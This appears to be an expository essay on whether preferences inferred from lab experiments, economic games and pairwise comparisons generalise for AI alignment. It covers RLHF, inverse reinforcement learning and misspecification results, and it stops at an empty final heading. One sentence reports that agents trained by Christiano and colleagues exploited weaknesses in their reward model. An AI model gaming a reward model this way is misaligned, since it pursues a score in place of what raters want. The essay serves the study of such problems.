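# External validity of behavioural experiments for inferring human preferences for AI alignment

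## Inferring preferences from choices, and what external validity means

Preference inference uses a person's choices or ratings to estimate what that person wants. Economists and psychologists have long practised it, and it has become a common way to give an AI system its goal. The choices often come from simple experiments in which a participant divides ten pounds with a stranger, picks one of two patients to receive a kidney, or marks the better of two chatbot answers. The system that uses the estimate then acts in a different setting, on other people and at a later date. External validity is the degree to which an experiment's result holds for other people, settings, tasks and times. Without it, the estimate is of little use to the system.

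The usual argument for inferring preferences instead of writing them down comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a fixed objective will resist interference even when that objective is wrong. He proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain about those preferences and treat human behaviour as the ultimate evidence about them. Even simple tasks are hard to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where a simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings will often give high scores to behaviour people don't want.

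Inverse reinforcement learning is one of two techniques that put the idea into practice. It starts from behaviour and infers a goal that would make the behaviour sensible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer instead supplies a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and the machine learns which actions score highly. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the inverse problem for behaviour that is already optimal and found that even then many reward functions fit the observed behaviour.

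Learning from human feedback replaces the demonstration with a comparison, which suits tasks that people can judge but cannot perform. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. They fitted a neural network, called a reward model, to the answers so that it could score the agent's actions, then trained the agent to maximise the predicted score. The contractors then compared clips of the agent's new behaviour. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Chatbot developers use the same method with pairs of written answers instead of clips.

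In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) surveyed 94 papers and found that 82% treat preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% do not name any particular group of people whose values the system should follow. The sample grew outward from four much-cited papers, including Christiano's, so it over-represents work on human feedback. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the field's general outlook "preferentist" and lists among its assumptions that human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences. This assumption matters because an estimate from a ten-minute survey should hold elsewhere if one stable set of preferences drives a person's behaviour everywhere, but may not if choices depend heavily on how and where someone asks the question.

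### The Bradley-Terry rule

Neither technique gets from choices to preferences without a choice model: an assumed rule linking the two, including how often people err. The commonest is the Bradley-Terry or logistic rule. Give each option a utility u, a number for how much the person wants it. The probability that the person picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If A and B have equal utility, the probability of choosing A is 0.50. If A's utility is higher by 1, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, about 0.88. To infer preferences, the analyst applies the rule in reverse, so if someone picks A 73 times in 100, the analyst infers a gap of about 1. Adding 5 to both utilities changes nothing, because the probability depends only on the gap. Christiano and colleagues compare this rule to the Elo ratings of chess players, where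 the difference in points predicts who will win.

The rule predicts few errors when the gap is large, but people make mistakes even on easy questions. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This caps the predicted probability of choosing the better clip at 0.95, no matter how large the gap is, and lowers the prediction for a gap of 2 from 0.88 to 0.84.

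Researchers still use the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) builds it into inverse reinforcement learning on the records of patients who did well and patients who deteriorated. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) fits it to comparisons that a vision-language model makes in place of a person, so the "preferences" are one step further from what anyone wants.

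### One case from choice to action

Kidney exchanges are a case where one can follow every step. Patients with a willing but incompatible donor trade donors with each other, and an algorithm searches for the set of swaps that yields the most transplants. Several sets often tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) broke the ties with preferences inferred from a survey.

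They first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which patient attributes a kidney allocation policy should consider. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers gave each attribute two possible values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. These values combine into eight patient profiles, which form 28 pairs. Another 289 people, each paid a dollar, imagined they had one kidney to allocate and chose between the two patients in every pair, making 8,092 choices in total.

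Freedman and colleagues write the Bradley-Terry rule as P(A over B) = p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)), where p is a positive score. This is the same rule with u equal to the logarithm of p. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank scored 1, the same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer scored 0.003. The rule therefore predicts that people choose the healthy patient over the same patient with cancer in remission 81% of the time (1/1.236).

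The adapted algorithm then used the scores to break ties. In simulations of five years of daily matching, the ordinary algorithm matched about 62% of patients whatever their profile. The adapted one matched roughly the same number overall, but it matched patients with the most favoured profile nearly twice as often as those with the least favoured. Nearly all of the change was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match. Freedman and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and advise against using the weights in a real exchange.

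The researchers pooled everyone's answers into a single set of scores. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that an algorithm using such scores always favours the higher-scoring profile. A preference shared by 51% of respondents therefore becomes as fixed a rule as one shared by 81%.

### Four economic games

Much of the evidence on whether people choose the same way outside the laboratory concerns choices about money. Economists use a handful of games to measure social preferences, meaning the concern for other people's outcomes, fairness or reciprocity that people show in their choices. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) ran the four best-known games at the London School of Economics with stakes of £10. Their versions work as follows.

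| Game | Moves | Payoffs in pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Player 1 gives x of £10 to Player 2, who has no move | Player 1: 10 − x. Player 2: x |
| Ultimatum | Player 1 offers x of £10; Player 2 accepts or rejects | If accepted: 10 − x and x. If rejected: 0 and 0 |
| Trust | Player 1 sends x of £10; the experimenter triples it; Player 2 sends back y | Player 1: 10 − x + y. Player 2: 3x − y |
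| Public goods | Four players with £10 each contribute c at the same moment; the experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally | Each player: 10 − c + half of all contributions |

Players who cared only about money, and expected the same of everyone else, would give nothing in the dictator, trust and public goods games and offer almost nothing in the ultimatum game. In the public goods game, a player earns more by keeping their money, but the group as a whole earns less. If all four players contribute everything, each goes home with £20, but if one of them contributes nothing, that player gets £25 and the others get £15 each.

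Actual players are more generous than that, though unevenly. In the dictator game, 37% gave nothing and a quarter gave exactly half. In the ultimatum game, where the other player could reject the split, only 3% offered nothing and 37% offered half. In the trust game, nearly half of the second players kept everything. Researchers commonly interpret the dictator's gift as altruism and the higher ultimatum offers as a response to the risk of rejection. But Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez note that a dislike of inequality could explain all of these behaviours, so inferring a motive from a sum of money already depends on a choice model.

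### Validity and reliability

An experiment is internally valid if what the researcher varied caused the difference in choices. The kidney survey has good internal validity because two profiles can differ in age alone. Half the participants also saw the two patients in reversed order, so position on the screen cannot explain a preference for the younger one.

External validity is whether a result holds outside the experiment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) follows the standard textbook framework, which considers whether a causal relationship holds across variations in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, give a formal version with populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. For preference inference, the result needs to hold in the target setting, the real situation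 in which a system will use the inferred preferences. A kidney exchange differs from the survey in all of these respects. The people with a stake in it are patients, donors and surgeons, their ages vary continuously instead of being only 30 or 70, the outcome is a transplant rather than a click, and the decision has real consequences. Time is another difference, since the survey answers date from 2016 and 2017. Even with the same individuals, treatments and outcomes, experimental and real-world effects may differ, as *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) stresses.

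A researcher who doubts that a drug trial generalises can measure recovery in ordinary hospitals, but nobody can measure a preference directly, so inferred preferences have to be checked against other behaviour. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) accordingly defines one form of external validity as consistency with an outside criterion, such as real purchases, that researchers *assume* to be a good proxy for true preferences. When a survey and a purchase disagree, the purchase may be the one that misrepresents what the person prefers.

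Test-retest reliability is how closely a person's answers agree when a researcher repeats the same measurement. It is a more modest property than external validity because it involves no new setting. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured something close to it by showing participants the same six dilemmas about who should receive a kidney twice in every session, over three to five sessions. They also fitted a separate model to each session's answers, because a person's answers can change even when the model does not. For example, someone who is nearly indifferent between two patients may answer a hard question differently the second time while weighing age and drinking exactly as before.

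Poor reliability limits how strongly people's answers can correlate with their behaviour outside the study. Under the usual assumption of independent errors, if answers on two occasions correlate at 0.5, they can correlate at most at about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with any outside behaviour, even one that researchers measure perfectly. High reliability does not guarantee external validity, since a person may give the same answer in every survey and consistently act differently outside it.

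Group results can hide changes in individual choices. Suppose 63 of 100 people choose patient A over patient B this week, and 63 of the same 100 do so next week. Perhaps nobody changed, or ten people switched from A to B and ten others from B to A.

### What might transfer

A claim that an experiment "generalises" can refer to the average level of a behaviour, the direction of an effect, the ranking of individuals, or the parameters of a fitted model (its utilities or weights). An invented example with four people shows that one of these can generalise when another does not. Each person has £10 and decides how much to give away, once alone and once with somebody watching, in a laboratory and in each of two places outside it.

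| | Laboratory: alone / watched | Office collection: alone / watched | Street appeal: alone / watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £1 / £3 | £4 / £5 | £0.20 / £0.20 |
| Ben | £2 / £4 | £3 / £4 | £0.40 / £0.40 |
| Cara | £3 / £5 | £2 / £3 | £0.60 / £0.60 |
| Dan | £4 / £6 | £1 / £2 | £0.80 / £0.80 |
| Average | £2.50 / £4.50 | £2.50 / £3.50 | £0.50 / £0.50 |

At the office, the average gift made alone is the same as in the laboratory, and an onlooker raises giving in both places. But Dan, the most generous in the laboratory, is the least generous at the office. A model fitted in the laboratory would also overestimate the onlooker's effect at the office, adding £2 to each gift, twice the increase seen there. On the street, the four people rank in the same order as in the laboratory, but the average gift is four-fifths lower and an onlooker makes no difference. Real data can resemble the office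 column. In Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's experiment, average play was similar to that in earlier laboratory studies, but individuals' choices did little to predict who helped or gave outside the laboratory.

Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that for most laboratory studies only the direction of a result needs to hold elsewhere, because such studies aim to identify general principles of behaviour. That standard is fair for testing a theory but too lenient for much of preference inference, where an AI system uses the fitted values themselves.

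How precise the scores must be depends on how the algorithm uses them. When the kidney scores only broke ties between equally large sets of transplants, they just had to be in the right order. Freedman and colleagues replaced them with evenly spaced weights from 0.993 to 1, and the matchings hardly changed. They did not let the scores decide how *many* patients to save, because no respondent had compared groups of different sizes. An algorithm that simply maximised the total score would give a kidney to one patient with a score of 1 rather than save four patients with scores of 0.236, which add up to 0.944. With the evenly spaced weights, even two of those four patients would outweigh the one.

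A reward model can have the same problem, because training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour scores highest, even if it is unlike anything the raters compared. Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting new comparisons during training to stop the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

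## What choices in a game can and cannot reveal in theory

### What a rejection implies

Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game offers Ruth £2 out of £10, and she rejects it. Someone who cared only about money would have taken the £2. The best-known explanation comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal outcomes. In their model, a person who receives x while the other player receives y has the utility

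U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The weight α, often called envy, is how much the person minds being behind, and β, often called guilt, is how much they mind being ahead.

If Ruth accepts, she gets £2 and the proposer gets £8. She is £6 behind, so her utility is 2 − 6α. If she rejects, both get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore prefers to reject if 2 − 6α is negative, that is, if α is above 1/3. If she would reject £2 but accept £3, which leaves her £4 behind, then α is between 1/3 and 3/4. We cannot learn β from her answers, because a responder who gets less than half is never ahead.

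This reasoning assumes that Ruth makes no mistakes. Under the logistic rule, with utilities in pounds, a person with no envy still rejects £2 about 12% of the time, so one rejection is weak evidence. An analyst who uses that rule can conclude that α is above 1/3 only if Ruth rejects the same offer more than half the time.

### Other reasons to turn down £2

Ruth may not mind the inequality itself but want to punish the proposer for choosing it. She may also be acting from a habit formed by dealing repeatedly with the same colleagues and shopkeepers, where refusing a bad deal today can bring a better one tomorrow. Or she may have misunderstood the rules. If she believes that a rejection could lead to a new offer of £5, and puts the chance of that offer above 40%, she expects to earn more by rejecting, so she could reject even if she cares only about money.

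All of these explanations fit the rejected £2, but they predict different choices in other games.

| Why Ruth rejects £2 | A computer picks the split at random | She is offered £2,000 out of £10,000 | The experimenter explains again that there is only one offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes being behind | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| She punishes mean proposers | Accepts | Accepts, if punishing is worth a fixed sum to her | Rejects |
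| Habit | Depends on what triggers the habit | Accepts, if the large sum makes her stop and think | Accepts, if the reminder breaks the habit |
| She expects a second offer | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

The computer test can show whether Ruth dislikes inequality or likes to punish only if another person still receives the £8. Otherwise nobody gets more than Ruth, and she accepts with either motive.

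Raising the stakes distinguishes between fewer explanations for rejecting an offer than one might expect. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, multiplying the sums by a thousand changes the value of accepting from 2 − 6α to 2,000 − 6,000α, which is negative for the same values of α. An envious person who rejects the small offer therefore also rejects the large one. If punishing a mean proposer is worth a fixed £5 to Ruth, she will give up £2 to do it but not £2,000. But if her wish to punish grows with the sum the proposer tries to keep, she rejects both offers too.

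An AI system negotiating for Ruth would need to know which explanation is right. It should turn down an unequal split that came about by chance if she dislikes inequality, but take it if she only wants to punish people who are mean to her. If she has misunderstood the rules, it should explain them to her.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even a complete record of what a person would do in every possible situation would not reveal what that person wants. An observer sees only the person's actions, which they model as the product of a reward function and a planner. The reward function is what the person wants, and the planner is everything that turns those wants into actions, including biases and mistakes.

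The basic result has a one-line proof. Take any reward function whatever. There is a planner that produces Ruth's behaviour from it, namely the planner that ignores the reward function and does what Ruth does. Armstrong and Mindermann call the following combinations degenerate, though each fits her behaviour perfectly:

- Ruth wants nothing, and all her actions are reflexes.
- Ruth is perfectly rational, and what she wants in each situation is to do exactly what she does.
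- Ruth wants the opposite of everything she does, and always picks the option she likes least.

More observation can remove some kinds of ambiguity. If two goals recommend the same action in one setting, a researcher can watch a rational person in a setting where the goals conflict. That does not work here, because the researcher can explain any new behaviour by changing the assumed planner. The tests in the table separate the explanations only because each row assumes that Ruth acts on her goal in a particular way. Someone who wants to punish mean proposers accepts the computer's offer only if she is sensible enough to notice that there is nobody to punish.

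Acting cautiously doesn't protect an assistant either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals. It implies that whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function that fits Ruth's behaviour for which the assistant's regret, the value lost by not acting in the best way for that function, is at least half the worst possible.

Scientists who face too many explanations usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, its Kolmogorov complexity. They then argue that simplicity doesn't help:

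1. Any planner and reward function that fit Ruth's behaviour can generate it, since a program only has to run the planner on the reward function. This takes one short instruction, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A programmer can build each degenerate pair from the behaviour with a few extra lines of code. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
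3. A programmer can also reverse the sign of both the planner and the reward function. The result is a Ruth who loves what the real Ruth hates and always chooses what she likes least. She behaves identically, and her description is hardly any longer.
4. The pair that people would recognise as correct must contain more information than the behaviour. It has to separate Ruth's biases from her wishes and give each bias a size. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. What counts as a bias also varies between cultures, between people and even within one person who has heard a new argument.

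On this argument, Occam's razor favours the degenerate pairs over the correct one. The early steps are proofs, given a reasonable programming language, but the last is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. Simplicity could not pick out the correct pair even if the shortest description of Ruth's behaviour contained her wishes, as it may if a brain with something like wishes produced that behaviour. The correct pair would then only tie with the degenerate ones.

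Another possible way out is to change the measure of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the correct pair is very short in some programming languages, but a programmer would need to know the answer to design such a language. They also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but show that a program for the Ruth who acts by reflex runs as fast as one for the behaviour itself. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because every degenerate pair has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Requiring the two to be similarly complex rules out these pairs but not mixtures, such as a Ruth who acts by reflex in half of all situations and is perfectly rational in the rest.

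Examining how a person reaches a decision is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Someone who could read her decision procedure could tell which explanation was right, but only if they already knew what each part of the procedure represented.

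People do work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation. Asking people what they want does not remove the need for such assumptions, because people's accounts of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

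Anyone who uses the logistic rule already assumes that people usually choose what they want. The theorem shows that the inferred preferences depend on an assumption of this kind, which the choices themselves cannot confirm. This doesn't make preference inference hopeless, but it matters how wrong the assumption can be before the inferred preferences are useless.

### When the choice model is wrong

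In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study an analyst who has unlimited data but assumes the wrong choice model. Under one standard, the inference succeeds if the inferred and true reward functions have the same best course of action. A stricter standard requires them to rank every course of action in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2023) explain in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that the stricter standard matters because, in most complex environments, a system cannot find the best course of action and has to choose among imperfect ones.

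An analyst who assumes that people always choose optimally has no protection if that assumption is wrong. The logistic rule, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality when they apply it to sequences of decisions, is much more robust. It meets the weaker standard as long as people actually take every action sometimes and the best action most often, but it meets the stricter standard only if the analyst is wrong about nothing except the noise level.

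A wrong noise level is guaranteed to be harmless only in the environment where the choices took place, where it stretches or shrinks all the utilities together. If Ruth rejects £2 73% of the time, the analyst infers that rejecting is better for her by 1. An analyst who assumes twice as much noise infers a gap of 2, but either way, she prefers to reject. Fehr and Schmidt's model fixes the value of each pound Ruth receives at 1, so the analyst can fit the larger gap only by raising α from 0.5 to 0.67. The model then implies that she wants to reject offers up to about £2.86 instead of £2.50. A system acting for her would accept £2.70 under the original noise level and refuse it under the doubled one, even though both fit her response to the £2 offer equally well.

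Systematic errors are worse. If Ruth would rather have £2 but rejects it from habit 73% of the time, an analyst who infers her preference from her most frequent choice will get it backwards.

None of the standard models is robust to mistakes about what an action leads to or how much people discount the future. Suppose Ruth cares only about money, meets the same proposer today and tomorrow, and values a pound tomorrow at 90p today. If she accepts £2, she will get another £2 tomorrow, worth £3.80 today in total. If she rejects it, tomorrow's offer will be £5, worth £4.50 today, so she rejects. An analyst who thinks tomorrow's offer will be the same either way concludes that α is above 1/3. Another analyst knows about the £5 but assumes Ruth values tomorrow's pound at only 50p. This analyst values accepting at £3 and rejecting at £2.50, so her rejection again looks like a dislike of inequality.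 Skalse and Abate find the result about discounting surprising because researchers often set the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, even with the right choice model, no standard method can guarantee that an inferred reward function will recommend the right actions once the consequences of actions or the discount rate change. Only a change in the starting point is always safe. The theorem concerns guarantees of an exact match, so it does not imply that transfer usually fails. They expect that nearly correct assumptions would lead to similar, though not identical, recommendations.

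In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) identify assumptions they consider reasonable under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. They checked this in control tasks with simulated and human data. Where those assumptions hold, a more accurate model of the person leads to more accurate inferences.

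Without such assumptions, a small error in the choice model can greatly change the inferred utilities. For example, Christiano and colleagues assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability of any choice by at most five percentage points. If a rater picks one clip 60% of the time, the assumption raises the inferred utility gap only from 0.41 to 0.45, but if the rater picks it 94% of the time, the gap rises from 2.75 to 4.49.

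A later review of this research, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors that shrank as the models improved. An analyst can also be wrong about which options a person had, and Freedman and colleagues showed that this is sometimes catastrophic. Instead of guessing people's biases, an analyst could learn them from data, but Shah and colleagues found serious practical difficulties when they tried this.

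### Comparing 476 utility functions

So far the analyst has assumed that Fehr and Schmidt's utility function is correct. But Ruth might dislike other people having money. If her utility falls by s for each pound the proposer gets, accepting gives her a utility of 2 − 8s, and she rejects when s is above 1/4. More ultimatum offers would do little to distinguish this spite from envy. A better test is to give Ruth £5 and let her choose whether the other player gets £1 or £3. A spiteful person chooses £1. An envious person is indifferent, since she is ahead either way, and someone who feels guilty about being ahead chooses £3.

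*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) used two-option dictator games of this kind. In the main experiment, 73 students played in groups of four to eight and received course credit but no money. The computer drew each payoff at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different games. The researchers compared 476 utility functions, each with a different combination of 14 possible features, such as envy or a reference point. They scored the functions with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit but penalises extra parameters, and treated a difference of more than 10 points as decisive.

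The best function has seven parameters. Four are weights on the player's own payoff, the other's payoff, envy and guilt. The other three are exponents, which let large differences count more or less than proportionally. Removing the weight on the other's payoff worsened the score by about 442 points, and merging envy with guilt worsened it by about 233.

Stanley and colleagues also measured beliefs separately from choices. They used dictator games, which remove the fear of rejection that can drive offers in the ultimatum game, and had participants privately predict other players' choices in some rounds. The weight participants gave to others' payoffs had almost no correlation (0.03) with the weight they expected others to give, so an analyst could not have inferred their beliefs from their choices.

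The separation was incomplete, because participants knew they might meet the same player again. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that some apparently spiteful choices may have been punishment for earlier rounds. All 476 functions also depend only on payoffs, so none could represent a wish to punish unkind intentions. The average envy weight was 0.02, against 0.68 for the player's own payoff. A player with those weights would prefer £2 out of £10 to both players getting nothing. If such a player rejected that offer in an ultimatum game, the reason would have to be something these functions leave out.

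The paper's summary figures warrant caution. It gives the ratio of self-interest to altruism as about three, nine and seven in different places. The figure of nine comes from only the 30 participants who remained after the researchers excluded everyone with a negative weight. The share of people with negative altruism is 27% in the introduction and 51% in the results. The estimates are also noisy. In simulations of players who followed a simple version of the model, the altruism that each player was programmed to expect of others correlated at 0.755 with the researchers' estimate of it. Real people, who don't follow the model exactly, are presumably harder to measure. The researchers compared the functions on the same games, so the comparison does not show whether the best-performing function would predict choices in a new task.

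### Carrying a result to another population

Sometimes an analyst only needs to forecast how often people will do something, not why. Suppose that in a laboratory 50% of students reject £2, but only 30% of older adults do. Four in five participants are students, so the overall rate is 46%. To forecast the rate in a town where four in five people are older adults, the analyst keeps each group's rate and changes the mix:

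P*(y) = Σ_z P(y|z) P*(z)

Here y is rejecting the offer, z is the group, P refers to the laboratory and P* to the town. The forecast is 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80, or 34%.

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim used causal diagrams to work out when formulas of this kind are valid. This one is valid only if students in the town reject offers as often as students in the laboratory do, and likewise for older adults. If the laboratory's students all study economics, and economics makes people more willing to accept low offers, z must include field of study as well as age. Every group in the town must also appear in the laboratory, because otherwise there is no measured rejection rate to reweight for that group.

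Even an accurate forecast of behaviour does not measure preferences. If a third of the townspeople will reject an offer of £2, but half of that third will do so from habit, an AI system that rejects the offer for the whole third will copy the mistake of those who act from habit.

Reweighting also fails when the laboratory itself affects the choice. Suppose that being watched by an experimenter raises the rejection rate for low offers by 20 percentage points in both groups. In private, 30% of students and 10% of older adults would reject, so the true rate in the town is 14%, but reweighting the laboratory results gives 34%. No change in the mix of ages can correct this, because both measured rates come from people under observation.

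The experimenter could let half the participants choose in private and add privacy to z. The formula would then use only the private rates and give 14%. This works for features that vary within the laboratory, but all the participants know they are in a study. Researchers would have to observe people elsewhere to learn how that knowledge affects their choices.

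## Laboratory experiments that change one feature of a game

Experimenters can measure the effect of privacy, or of any other feature they control, by running the same game with and without it. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, draw on experiments of this kind to argue that laboratory games often make people look more generous than they are in markets. In their model, a person who takes action a has the utility

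U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

W is the effect of the action on the person's wealth, and v is the sum at stake. M is the moral cost or benefit of the action. It depends on n, the strength of the social norms against the action, and s, how closely others are watching.

Levitt and List leave the shape of M open, but a simple version shows how the model works. Suppose Sam plays a dictator game with v pounds and gives away a share g. Falling short of an equal split costs him k(½ − g)², where k is larger when someone is watching. His utility is v(1 − g) − k(½ − g)², which is highest at

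g = ½ − v/(2k)

or at zero if the formula gives a negative number. With £10 and k = 25, Sam gives 30%. If closer scrutiny raises k to 50, he gives 40%, and if privacy lowers it to 10, he gives nothing. An analyst who sees only the 30% and treats it as Sam's fixed level of altruism will be wrong about both other situations.

Levitt and List discuss six ways in which a laboratory differs from everyday life. Experimenters watch participants closely and can usually tell who made which choice. Participants bring their own context, such as past experience and social norms, which the experimenter cannot fully control. The sums of money at stake are usually small. The participants are volunteers, often students. The session offers only a few options and lasts about an hour. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list earlier and later experiments on most of these factors and conclude that every factor tested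 matters in at least some cases.

### Who is watching

Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) varied whether the experimenter could find out what each dictator gave. Levitt and List report that 22 of 48 dictators (46%) gave at least $3 out of $10 under normal conditions, but only 12 of 77 (16%) did so when the experimenter could not link choices to people. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that concern for what others think, rather than a taste for fairness, may explain the giving. Two later studies cast doubt on the result. Elaborate secrecy may also hint to participants that the experimenter expects them to behave badly, in which case the experiment changed two things at once.

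Even a small change to a game can affect whether people give. Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler ran a dictator game in which some dictators saw a picture of a pair of eyes on the computer screen. With the eyes, 88% gave something, compared with 55% without them, though the picture didn't let anyone learn more about what the dictators did.

A more drastic change is to hide the experiment. List did this with sports-card dealers. A card's value depends on small flaws that an untrained buyer can hardly see, so a dealer can take a high price and hand over a poor card. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, just as students do in similar games with invented goods. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, where the dealers did not know anyone was recording their behaviour. Dealers who thought the buyer could not have the card graded, or was unlikely to come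 back, gave hardly any extra quality for a higher price.

In *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving* (2013), Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer disguised a dictator game as a chance encounter at bus stops in Las Vegas. A passer-by gave casino chips to people waiting for a bus while a stranger stood nearby. Nobody who thought the chips were an ordinary windfall shared them with the stranger, but people who knew they were in an experiment often did.

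Compared with the results from showing eyes on the screen, these two studies are stronger evidence that people behave differently when they know they are in a study, but they are harder to interpret. A dealer at a card show is surrounded by competitors and in the middle of a day's work, so moving from the laboratory to the show changed more than whether the dealer knew about the experiment.

### Taking money and earning it

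In the standard dictator game, giving nothing is the least generous choice available to the dictator. List (2007) and Nicholas Bardsley (2008) each added the option of taking money from the other player. In the version that Levitt and List describe, the dictator has $10 and can give any of it away or take up to $10 from the other player. Dictators gave little when they had the option to take.

This is hard to explain with the usual choice models. If Sam prefers giving £3 to giving nothing because he likes the resulting split better, he should still prefer it when he can also take money, since both old options are still there. Fehr and Schmidt's utility function implies this, as does any function that depends only on the final payoffs. Under the logistic rule, a new option can attract some choices, but the ratio of £3 gifts to £0 gifts should stay the same. A dictator who stops giving and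 keeps the original sum is responding to which options are available. One explanation is that keeping everything feels decent when the dictator could have taken money, rather than mean, as it does when it is the worst option available.

Some people share money in the dictator game only because they are asked to. Edward Lazear and colleagues let people pay to avoid playing, and concluded that most of those who shared did so without wanting to. Levitt and List compare avoiding the game to crossing the road to avoid a beggar. An AI that took these people's gifts as evidence that they want to give would make donations for them that they would have paid to avoid.

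The source of the money also matters. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (2002), Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren had some dictators earn the money by answering test questions before they divided it. Most of these dictators kept everything. People in dictator games usually divide a windfall, so a preference inferred from their choices may not apply to a salary.

### Larger sums

In Levitt and List's model, money usually matters more as the stakes rise, but the moral cost of being selfish can rise too. They cite an experiment by Jeffrey Carpenter and colleagues in which raising the total from $10 to $100 reduced the median gift from 40% to 20% of the total, though the dollar amount rose from $4 to $20. Sam's formula fits both figures if k rises from 50 to about 167, so the moral cost grows more slowly than the stakes. If k had stayed at 50, Sam would have given nothing out of $100, and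 if it had grown tenfold, he would still have given 40%. Cherry and colleagues found no perceptible difference between games for $10 and $40, so an experiment with a narrow range of stakes can miss the effect.

Raising the stakes in ultimatum games can also help explain why people reject low offers. In Slovakia, Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth raised the total from 60 to 1,500 koruna, about eight days' wages, and responders became more willing to accept any given percentage below half. Steffen Andersen and colleagues used far larger sums and a design that produced many low offers in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011). They found that rejections approached zero as the stakes rose.

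Fehr and Schmidt's model of envy predicts the same rejections whatever the stakes. These results fit better with a limited willingness to pay for punishment, or with a habit of rejecting low offers that people drop when the sums are large. They also mean that an AI system should not use its owner's rejections of £2 to decide whether the owner would turn down £2,000.

### Different participants and longer periods

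Fehr and List ran trust games with chief executives and students in Costa Rica. The executives sent and returned more money than the students. Levitt and List point out that the executives may be more trusting in everyday life, may care more about looking good to an experimenter, or may have found the sums trivial. Who volunteers may also affect the results. Some of the sports-card dealers List later observed at the show had declined to take part in the laboratory experiment. They seemed less generous to buyers than the dealers who had agreed, but there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant.

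Most games end before anyone can tell whether the behaviour lasts. In many of them, players in the role of workers respond to a higher wage by writing down a higher number for their effort. Uri Gneezy and List tested this by giving an unexpected raise to some people doing an actual job. Those workers did considerably more for the first few hours, but over the following days they did no more than workers who got no raise. An analyst with data from only the first few hours would conclude that people repay generous employers with hard work.

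### From one feature to a whole situation

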